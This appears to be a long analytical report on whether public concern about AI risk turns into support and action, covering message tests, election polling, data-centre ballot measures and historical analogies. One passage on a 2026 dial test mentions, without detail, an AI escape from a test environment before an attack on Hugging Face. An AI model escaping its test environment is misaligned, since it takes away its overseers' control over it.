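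This method ranks messages without showing whether any of them works. Suppose that 12 people in 100 would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 10 after reading about children, and 8 after reading about extinction, compared with 2 who would sign anyway. Extinction would come last even though it quadrupled the number of signatures. It would also tie for last if the figures were 3, 2 and 2, and the messages had little or no effect. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a control group that reads nothing. Respondents were also judging what would persuade them, which people may not know.

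The results don't show that personal messages work best, either. People over 65 engaged most with the messages about jobs and children, though most of them have presumably retired and have grown-up children. People without children ranked the theme of children second. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can be concrete without being about the reader, and these people seem to have been thinking of others.

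*Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist's proposal for a charity that would train people to talk about AI risk, accepts the ranking but notes that it comes from a single report arguing for one strategy. Commenters on the proposal doubted that public engagement is what AI safety most lacks. Politicians may react differently from the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post, otherwise agrees with Trippenbach and colleagues but reports that the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

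### Tests in 2026

The same post describes a trial that comes closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial that measured the willingness of 3,467 British adults to act after reading about different harms from AI. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Social Change Lab probably scaled the index so that the top harm scored 100, in which case the scores don't show how many people each text would move to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post doesn't break down the signatures by what people had read.

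Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act when the harm was happening now and when they were concerned for others, especially people they felt responsible for. These are correlations, since participants weren't randomly assigned to feel angry, but they suggest that fear for oneself isn't what makes people act, and that group concern may matter more than personal concern or concern for humanity as a whole.

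Social Change Lab had an interest in finding a usable answer. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its request for $52,750 on the grant website Manifund, it promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately and listed the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation among its recent funders.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, obtained a different ranking in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Its respondents rated "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. Extinction is obviously relevant to a question about advanced AI, whereas Social Change Lab measured readiness to act. People can consider extinction an excellent reason not to build advanced AI without being ready to act on that view.

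Sponsors with party interests may test messages to win votes rather than to build support for regulation. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose Research (2026) survey that tested a message about job losses. It objects that the job-loss figure was false and that the survey measured how far the message moved voters toward Democratic candidates. Even a message that moves voters this way very effectively may not raise support for any AI rule, and it could reduce Republican votes for one.

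The most direct evidence on loss of control comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, listeners turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence. Engagious tested a script on groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July 2026, and a revised one in August. The July script based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

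In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of July's attack on Hugging Face, including the escape from a test environment that preceded it. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable effect, saying that people who had dismissed catastrophe as scaremongering now took it seriously. This fits the argument about reference points, because an actual incident gave people something to picture. But Engagious had no control group, and it changed other parts of the script, for instance by openly acknowledging that the risk sounds like science fiction. It was also looking for the most persuasive case for guardrails.

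### A personal threat, a societal threat or neither

Two of the reasons that Trippenbach and colleagues give for the warning's failure are that people push it away because it reminds them of their own death, and that people can't connect it to their lives. These are hard to combine, because only the first involves taking the warning as a personal threat. Each may be true of different people, but a more vivid story would help those who feel no connection and drive away those who are already frightened.

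People who hear a warning can also see no real threat, either to society or to themselves. The August participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and many conservatives seem to have thought of the danger as something from such films before they heard about a real incident. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a survey of 2,911 people in Britain, asked respondents to explain AI to a friend. Among those whose answers could be classified, about 11% described AI as something supernatural or out of science fiction. The share was 18% among the group labelled Alarmed Populists, 97% of whom were concerned about AI and only 3% of whom trusted the government.

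Diffusion.Au also held focus groups with 48 people and sorted the participants by whether they thought institutions could still act on AI. People who spoke of dread and of machines outrunning us tended to have given up, and they felt they were losing control over their own lives. People who blamed the rich and powerful, or who worried about Britain's independence, tended to demand government action. Diffusion.Au concludes that messages should name a culprit before describing the harm. It also found that a message about dependence on American technology did better than one about existential risk.

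This suggests that the personal side of a catastrophe warning may lead to resignation and the societal side to demands for rules. The evidence is thin, however. People who have given up on politics will use gloomier words, so the resignation may have come before the dread. In addition, the message about American technology was meant to raise support for British AI rather than for stricter rules.

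A better test would vary the date of the catastrophe, as Menon and Zhang did with forecasts about jobs, and compare age groups. If a warning about 2060 raised support for regulation among 75-year-olds as much as one about 2030 did, the 75-year-olds must have been thinking of others.

### How little room there is for support to rise

Raising concern, raising support for a rule and getting someone to act are different things, and the tests measured support the least. Wilson reports in *Effective AI Outreach* that short explanations of AI risk increased both concern and support for regulation. But Wilson advocates for AI safety outreach, and the pilot had only 100 participants.

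In July, Engagious found that people supported all six policies it described whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, a "kill switch" and more local say over data centres. People have reasons besides catastrophe to want these. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation". Some liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

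A persuasive warning has few people left to convince when nearly everyone already supports a rule. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, while 59% supported national-security testing by the federal government. Only 21% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was mandatory standards. If a message won over a quarter of the people who don't yet support each measure, support would rise by about 20 points for the ban, 10 for testing and 3.5 for the off switch. An experiment with 500 people who read the message and 500 who don't could easily miss the 3.5-point increase, because the margin of error would be about 4 points.

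| Measure | Support without the message | Support with it | Gain in points | Margin of error on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | 86% | 89.5% | 3.5 | ±4 |
| National-security testing | 59% | 69% | 10 | ±6 |
| Ban rather than standards | 21% | 41% | 20 | ±6 |

The message is equally persuasive in every row, but a researcher who asked only about the off switch would probably report no effect.

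Question wording can matter more than any message. When the alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, 42 points more than when the alternative was mandatory standards. The description of those standards mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control, so the people who chose them had just read a short warning of catastrophe.

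## Whether worry turns into votes, petitions and local campaigns

People can tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules without giving up money, time or a competing goal, so someone who cares intensely can give the same answer as someone who had never considered the matter before the poll. Fewer people follow through when support takes even a small effort. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people promised to sign a petition than signed one. A long list of supporters can also be weak evidence of commitment. The industry group Build American AI advertises more than 500,000 supporters, but Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, reports that the group spent at least half a million dollars on ads to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each.

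### How researchers measure salience

The best-known measure is Gallup's open-ended question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February, 29% of respondents named the government or its leadership and 20% named immigration, according to *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* (Gallup, 2026). Because respondents have to think of the problem themselves, one that worries nearly everybody can still be named by almost no one. The question is also about the country, so it may miss a personal fear that decides someone's vote.

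Pollsters can instead read out a list of issues and ask people to choose one or rate each. A list reminds people of issues they would not have mentioned, and people who rate each issue can call them all important.

In a candidate-choice experiment, researchers describe pairs of invented candidates, randomly varying their party, experience and positions, and ask respondents which they would vote for. If candidates who favour mandatory safety tests for AI win 52% of these choices and candidates who oppose them win 48%, the position has an effect of four points, which researchers can compare with the effect of a position on taxes. But the experiment tells every respondent the candidates' views on AI, which many real voters never learn, so it measures how much those views would affect votes if everyone knew them.

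When pollsters ask voters directly whether an issue influenced their vote, the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a survey of 1,952 registered voters that the polling firm TrueDot.ai ran for OpenAI in late October 2026. TrueDot asked a random half of the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether the positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote.

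The table gives AI's place in several measures from October and November 2026. The New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the October NBC figure from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), and the Cygnal figure from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The rest come from Lundry.

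| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October, national | Most important issue in deciding one's vote, in one's own words | AI or data centres: under 0.5%, joint 19th |
| New York Times/Siena, October, battleground states | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the US today | AI: 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
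| TrueDot, 29 October | Most important issue in one's vote | Data centres: 3%, 14th of 15 |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove one's vote | AI: 1%, last |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Whether AI data centres were "crucial" to one's vote | About 25% |
| NBC exit poll, 3 November | How big a factor AI and data centres were in one's vote for Congress | Crucial 23%, major 33% |

These results are compatible because few voters put AI first, but many call it a factor in their vote when a pollster brings it up. If NBC's exit question inflated the answers as much as TrueDot's blunter version did, its 56% total would fall to about 32% (56 × 33/57). In the same exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial or major factors.

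Even 1% of voters can matter in a close race. If 1% decide on AI alone, and four in five of them choose the candidate who promises stricter rules when they would otherwise have split evenly, that candidate's lead grows by 0.6 points (0.8 − 0.2). If 3% vote this way, it grows by 1.8 points. Brad Carson, who leads the pro-safety campaign network Public First, has made much the same argument to sceptics. Hashim and colleagues point out that abortion and gun safety have never been top-five issues for most Americans, yet each has enough single-issue voters to swing elections. AI has no such base so far, and it affected almost nobody's vote in 2024, but it ranked above crime and racism in the New York Times/Siena battleground poll.

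### The midterm elections of November 2026

*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats did so more than Republicans. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, though most messages were about bills, tax breaks and corruption.

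Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* instead attributes the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) takes a similar view.

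Hashim's judgment fits the voter surveys better. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but that most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that an exit poll by Hart Research for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters. That poll measured which party people prefer on the issue, and people who were voting Democratic anyway would tend to prefer the Democrats on it.

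Vote totals can still understate an issue's influence, because candidates may change position to remove it from the contest. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had promoted his state as a hub for AI data centres. Before the election he made it the second state to pause their construction, and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also turned against some projects, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Abbott still lost to an opponent who had promised to halt approvals. When both candidates oppose data centres, voters can't choose between them on that issue, even though the candidates changed position because they feared those voters. Reason uses this to explain why Democrats who led with data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. There are several other possible explanations, including that candidates who were already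 behind may have chosen the issue because it was a popular attack.

### What the campaign groups achieved

Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

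Hashim writes that the safety groups had big wins while the industry groups failed. The claim about the industry groups is easier to defend. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina, its only competitive general-election race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most of its other general-election money went to safe seats, where a win isn't evidence that the spending worked.

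The safety group Public First has a more mixed record. Its largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and the industry group Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry group gained nothing on policy. In the general election, most Republicans backed by either network lost, which probably reflects the national swing to the Democrats more than voters' views of AI. Groups also choose candidates partly for their chances of winning, so their win rates are a poor guide to whether their money or their cause moved votes.

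### Who opposes data centres, and what they fear

A data centre is the clearest case of local exposure to AI, because it stands in a particular place. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed one locally, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed. In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were against. Younger adults were more opposed than older ones, which is the reverse of what one might expect with a new technology. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), 70% of adults under 30 opposed new centres in their area, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over.

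Public opinion on data centres changed fast. An August 2025 survey had found Americans divided, Pluribus News reports. By the time the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* surveyed more than 3,200 adults, support for a local centre had fallen from a little under half to about 20% in six months. Some of this opinion is still unsettled. Climate Power's *GSG Data Center Survey Memo* (June 2026) found that one in five voters near existing, planned and disputed sites had heard nothing about data centres, and that experience of local disputes strongly shaped how people saw the issue. Plautz and Marshall's *What do people know about data centers?* (2026) describes a February poll for Politico in which views swung when the question linked projects to Donald Trump.

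Most people who oppose a data centre "in their community" have none planned there, so the national polls mainly measure their feelings about a hypothetical one. Stockton University's poll of New Jersey voters, which Lundry cites, is more informative because it varied the distance. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, 52% opposed them in New Jersey, and 65% opposed one in their own town. They objected most to the closest data centres, even though people see more risk from AI in general for others than for themselves.

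Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres in TrueDot's survey, named by 23% of respondents, ahead of strain on the grid (15%), harms from AI itself (15%) and water use (13%). But bills alone can't explain the extra opposition in New Jersey to data centres in people's own towns. A utility spreads its costs over all its customers, so a centre two counties away could raise a household's bill about as much as one nearby. The extra opposition must come largely from something else. In polling described in Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), support depended more on whether people expected a centre to make their community a better or worse place to live than on any other single factor.

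Some of the anger is also about who makes the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the facilities.

### What the opponents have won

Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November, and the side that wanted to restrict data centres won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mills, using a narrower count, gives 40 of 41. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot, and about 80% of voters voted to overturn each one.

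These voters don't represent the whole country, since measures reach the ballot mostly where residents or councils already want to stop something. Campaigners have also won elsewhere. In Festus, Missouri, a city of 12,000 facing a $6 billion project, residents' groups drove neighbours to the polls in August. A Republican county candidate who had criticised how officials communicated about the project beat rivals with no recorded position, according to the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*.

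The size of the majorities depended on what voters had to decide:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether residents want data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

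Only five measures were about procedure, and their average would be 57% without the one in Harwood, North Dakota. Some people also oppose adopting zoning for unrelated reasons. Still, the pattern is discouraging for supporters of catastrophic-risk policy, which consists largely of procedures such as testing, audits and incident reports. Large majorities favour these in polls, but voters who turn out to stop a building they can picture may not turn out to support inspections.

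### Whether the opposition extends to rules on AI models

Annenberg's two surveys are the best evidence that anger about local data centres mostly doesn't turn into support for AI regulation. Opposition to the data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while demand for AI regulation held steady. Demand for regulation was already at 68%, which left it less room to grow, but it could still have risen substantially.

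Other evidence suggests an overlap. In Cygnal's post-election poll, people asked which industries Democrats should crack down on put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. In a discussion reported by Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angry less about any one thing AI was doing than about the world "spinning faster" and out of their control. Anger that broad might lead voters to support rules on AI models or social media, or it might not lead them to support any particular rules.

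Restricting data centres could slow AI development, whether or not that is the aim. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States. But a moratorium doesn't require any safety testing, and developers can build in another state or country. The opponents would also have little reason to resist a centre that paid its own electricity costs and stood far from any town, even if it was used to train the most dangerous model yet.

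### Direct stakes and broad campaigns

The people most affected have organised in several disputes over AI, including the one over data centres. The table lists some of these groups alongside campaigns about catastrophic risk.

| Who campaigned | What they sought | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television actors | Control over digital copies of themselves | A contract, after a 118-day strike in 2023, that requires studios to get their consent and pay them |
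| Parents of teenagers who died or came to harm after using chatbots | Protection for minors | A California law on companion chatbots in 2025, and a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s at the company Character.AI |
| Illustrators | Consent and payment for the use of their work in training | A ruling in 2024 that let their main copyright claims proceed, but no trial three years after they sued |
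| Truck drivers' union | A human driver in heavy self-driving trucks | Two bills through California's legislature, in 2023 and 2024, both of which the governor vetoed |
| Signatories of a 2023 open letter | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | No pause |
| Supporters of catastrophic-risk laws in California and New York | Safety duties for the largest developers | A veto in California in 2024, then laws in both states in 2025 |

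People with direct stakes do not always succeed, as the drivers and illustrators have found. The actors had leverage that few other people have, because studios could not make films without them. The parents could sue because American courts generally hear only people who have themselves been harmed. Strikes and lawsuits are therefore open mainly to people with personal stakes, but those people may not be acting for themselves. A mother who sues over her son's death can no longer protect him, and may be suing to protect other people's children.

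The groups with direct stakes also asked for less. A consent clause costs a studio far less than a pause would cost an AI company. Supporters of catastrophic-risk laws still won them in two states without a mass movement, by relying on sympathetic legislators and expert advocates. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, reported in Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*, came only after both states had passed their laws.

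The two kinds of campaign came together in mid-2025, when Congress considered a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a deal on it with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, but withdrew within a day, and the Senate dropped the moratorium. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts that Hashim had just lamented that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. Blackburn, whose state is home to the country-music industry, said she reversed her position to protect children and artists. By her account, people with concrete grievances preserved the states' power to pass safety laws, including those of California and New York.

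### Whether personal stakes explain who acts

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups. Everyone gains from a successful campaign whether or not they took part, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others, especially in a large group.

Self-interest can give someone much less reason to campaign for a law against extinction risk than against a local data centre, as some invented figures show. Suppose a data centre would cost a resident $5,000 in noise, bills and lost property value, and her campaigning raises the chance of blocking it by one in 100. Her effort is worth $50 to her, perhaps enough for an evening of knocking on doors. Suppose also that a law would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 to her on Jones's figures. If her campaigning raises the chance of Congress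 passing the law by one in ten million, her effort is worth one cent to her. If she cares as much about every other American as about herself, the same effort is worth about $3.4 million.

Self-interest could therefore lead people to protest against a data centre, but it can hardly explain why anyone campaigns to prevent human extinction. The calculation doesn't fully explain political action, because it also implies that almost nobody should vote in a national election. But it suggests why millions of people can agree that AI endangers humanity while few act on it. People may support regulation because of their judgments about society, but take action because of personal or local stakes.

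Several findings count against this. Wilmington's developer had reportedly dropped out over the summer, and residents still voted down the rezonings by landslides, though they may have feared another buyer. In Social Change Lab's trial, people concerned for others were more willing to act, and a text about environmental harms worked better than one about job losses. Kinder and Kiewiet found that personal economic discontent slightly reduced turnout. Hardship takes up time and energy, so workers who lose their jobs to AI may be less active than the neighbours who worry about them.

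Better evidence would come from records of who takes part. If people living a mile from a proposed data centre were no more likely to vote on it than people across the county, proximity would not explain turnout. Researchers could also follow workers in occupations that AI is shrinking and see whether they join campaigns more often than similar workers in other occupations. The inference that personal stakes lead people to act would fail most clearly if a campaign about superintelligence drew large crowds in towns with no data centre, no layoffs and no lawsuit.

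## How long public support for preventing rare disasters lasts

Two American states have passed laws on catastrophic AI risk without a mass movement, so a mandate can exist even when few people march for it. But public support may fade once the news that produced it does, and a law may not survive after the politicians who passed it leave office. Research on other issues suggests four possible reasons: the public loses interest, people think the government has done enough, voters don't reward prevention, or a law has nobody to defend it.

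### How attention fades and demand is met

The economist Anthony Downs, in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), argued that American attention to domestic problems rises and falls in an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also feels confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
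3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about a threatening subject, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up earlier usually survive and often still have some effect.

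Downs argued that public alarm mostly follows this cycle rather than real conditions, so attention to AI could fall while AI systems become more dangerous. He expected the cycle to affect problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15% of the population, that come from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting in themselves. Job losses from AI could fit this description, since most people might keep their jobs and enjoy cheaper services. Extinction would hurt everyone, but it has no victims yet, so it gives people even less to focus on than a problem with a few million victims.

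Downs based his issue-attention cycle on examples such as poverty and urban riots and did not test it statistically, so it can't predict how long interest in AI will last. Pew's figures are slight evidence against it, because concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has stayed level for three years. But Downs was writing about how intense public interest is, and people can stay worried about a problem they seldom think about.

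Demand for rules can also fall because the government acts. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough. His model is:

R = P* − P

R is how much more policy the public wants, which is the level it prefers (P*) minus the current level (P). Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, and the public prefers 7 but the current level is 2, so R is 5. A law that raises strictness to 5 reduces R to 2, although nobody has become less worried about AI. If an alarming new system then raises the preferred level to 8, R grows to 3.

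Wlezien tested the model on opinions about federal spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured demand by subtracting the percentage of people who thought the government spent too much from the percentage who thought it spent too little. Each 1% real increase in defence appropriations lowered demand for defence spending by 2.7 points. A ten-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union raised it by 6.6 points in the same year and by another 6 the next. Demand also drifted upward by about 11.5 points a year, so the defence budget had to grow by about 4.3% a year in real terms (11.5 ÷ 2.7) to keep demand from rising. These estimates come from only 15 annual observations, but the effect of appropriations remained when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

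The public reacted much less to spending on health, education, welfare, cities and the environment. Demand fell by only 0.18 points for each 1% increase, and people generally responded to total spending across these areas rather than to spending on each programme. Wlezien attributes this to people hearing less about these budgets. Technical rules on AI may also go unnoticed, and if so, they would not reduce demand for more regulation.

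Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes later work by Stuart Soroka and Wlezien, who found that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the whole public responds to that signal, not only the best informed. If people learn from the headlines only that Congress has passed an AI safety law, a weak law could satisfy as much demand for regulation as a strong one.

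### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians may neglect prevention that the public wants if it wins them no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied this using the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party gained votes in counties that had received more federal money for disaster relief, or for preparedness such as flood control. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election.

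| | Relief after disasters | Preparedness before them |
|---|---|---|
| Average federal spending per year, 1985–2004 | $3.05 billion | $195 million |
| Change in the president's party's vote when spending in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person | +0.77 points | None detectable |
| Effect of an extra $1 on future damage | None detectable | About $7 less within one election cycle, about $15 less in total |

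They estimated that about $27,000 of relief bought one additional vote. They calculated the $15 by assuming that preparedness projects lose 6% of their value each year and discounting future savings at 4% a year. The $15 is an average, so the next project the government funds might save less.

Healy and Malhotra then separated payments to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, from collective help, such as clearing debris. Only the payments to individuals won votes. This suggests that voters reward what they personally receive, and that an AI law that prevents a disaster would earn its sponsors less gratitude than payments to disaster victims would.

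However, the study could detect only how voters responded to what their own county received. If voters across the country approved of a president who prepared for floods, wherever the money went, the president's party would gain in every county at once, and the researchers' adjustment for national conditions would remove that gain. This is Kramer's objection in reverse, because the comparison hides voters' judgments about the country.

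*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the view that voters don't care about prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% chose prevention as the priority, against 20% for relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or more relief. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

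Their samples were not random, and it is easy to support a hypothetical tax. But they also found that since 1990 voters approved 82% of the disaster-preparedness referendums that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of all referendums from legislatures. In California in 2006, 59.6% of likely voters with an opinion told pollsters they would support a flood-prevention bond, and it won 64.3% of the vote.

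The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear which politicians have funded it. Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, but in a real election voters seldom hear about a flood that a levee prevented. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If politicians make the same mistake about AI, they could see little reason to act even when public support for prevention is strong.

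Gilens and colleagues call these attitudes sociotropic, meaning based on concern for society, because people's own exposure to disasters did not predict support for prevention in their data or in an earlier study. In their view, people want to avoid suffering and spend the nation's money sensibly. If so, support would not depend on who has recently been hurt.

### Why laws need defenders

Public support can help pass a law but do little to protect it afterward. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happens to general-interest reforms, which are major changes that make government more rational or benefit a broad public. His leading example is the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed dozens of tax breaks for businesses and investors and used the added revenue to lower rates. Both parties celebrated it, but over the next twenty years the coalition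 behind it fell apart, and politicians of both parties created new tax breaks for capital gains, education savings and the energy industry.

Patashnik argues that reforms erode in this way because the few people who lose from them have a lot at stake and stay active after a defeat, while the many who benefit each gain only a little and stop paying attention. A reform survives if it changes this balance, for instance by leading companies to make investments that depend on the new rules, by dividing the opponents, or by replacing the institutions through which they had influence.

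In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that opinion polls taken when a law passes are not a very reliable guide to whether it will last, and that organised supporters usually matter more. He cited research that put a programme's chance of being changed or ended at 4–5% a year during its first ten years, or 34–40% over the decade. Other research he cited found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law passed by one party alone than one with support from both parties, even if both laws received the same number of votes.

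Public support also depends on when costs and benefits arrive. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, elderly Americans protested against a 1988 Medicare reform because they had to pay premiums immediately for benefits they would receive later, and the protests led to its repeal. The timing is even worse for catastrophic-risk policy, because its main benefit is that a disaster never happens. Patashnik also says it is much harder to build a broad coalition around rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease than around a pension that people can see.

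The losses from strict safety rules would fall mainly on AI companies, which have the money to keep fighting the rules. But the rules could also create defenders, such as independent testing firms, government evaluators, insurers and AI companies that have already paid to comply. A ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built yet would create fewer defenders, because the only continuing work would be checking that developers obey.

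### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, American peace campaigners proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nuclear war would have harmed both individuals and society, as would human extinction from AI. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* attributes the campaign's growth beyond pacifists and environmentalists to President Reagan's confrontational rhetoric, arms build-up and October 1981 remark that a limited nuclear war was possible.

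In March 1982, a Democrat and a Republican in each house of Congress introduced a nuclear freeze resolution, according to the National Academies. About three-quarters of a million people marched in New York on 12 June, by the count in Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that petitions gathered more than 2.3 million signatures and that the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it that autumn. Support for the freeze averaged 72% in five polls in 1983, almost exactly the same as in 1982.

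Public support for a nuclear freeze achieved little in Congress. The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* called it non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan's supporters had amended it so that any freeze would end unless arms reductions followed within a set time. The Republican Senate was unlikely to pass it, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it. He won re-election in 1984, carrying 49 states.

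One reason was that many supporters gave the issue little weight. Ranney (1983) calculated that turnout averaged 37.6% on the freeze measures, compared with 40.2% for all referendums in 1982. The comparison is rough because the measures were in different states, but the freeze did not draw unusually high turnout.

Opponents also attacked the freeze where public support was weakest. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation the day after the November votes, argued that Americans had consistently opposed arms agreements that would leave their country inferior or rely on the Soviets to police themselves. A poll for Time found that 39% agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the campaign's leaders. In March 1983, Reagan proposed a system to shoot down incoming missiles, which let people who feared nuclear war support him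 without supporting a freeze.

Opinion held steady for two years, which counts against the idea that concern about a shared catastrophe quickly disappears. The thermostat model would predict this, since policy hadn't changed. The case also shows that 72% support doesn't guarantee a law. The freeze campaign may also have had an indirect effect. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an activist's account, credits it with pushing Reagan to negotiate. In 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles, though changes in the Soviet Union were at least as important in bringing it about.

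### Money for the next pandemic

Covid-19 is a harder test, because tens of millions of people experienced the disaster directly. By March 2022, it had killed nearly a million Americans. The Biden administration's plan of September 2021, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, estimated that preparing for the next pandemic would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. In its budget proposal of March 2022, the administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years. Congress funded neither request. It did create a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but in September 2023 it let important parts of the country's main preparedness law expire.

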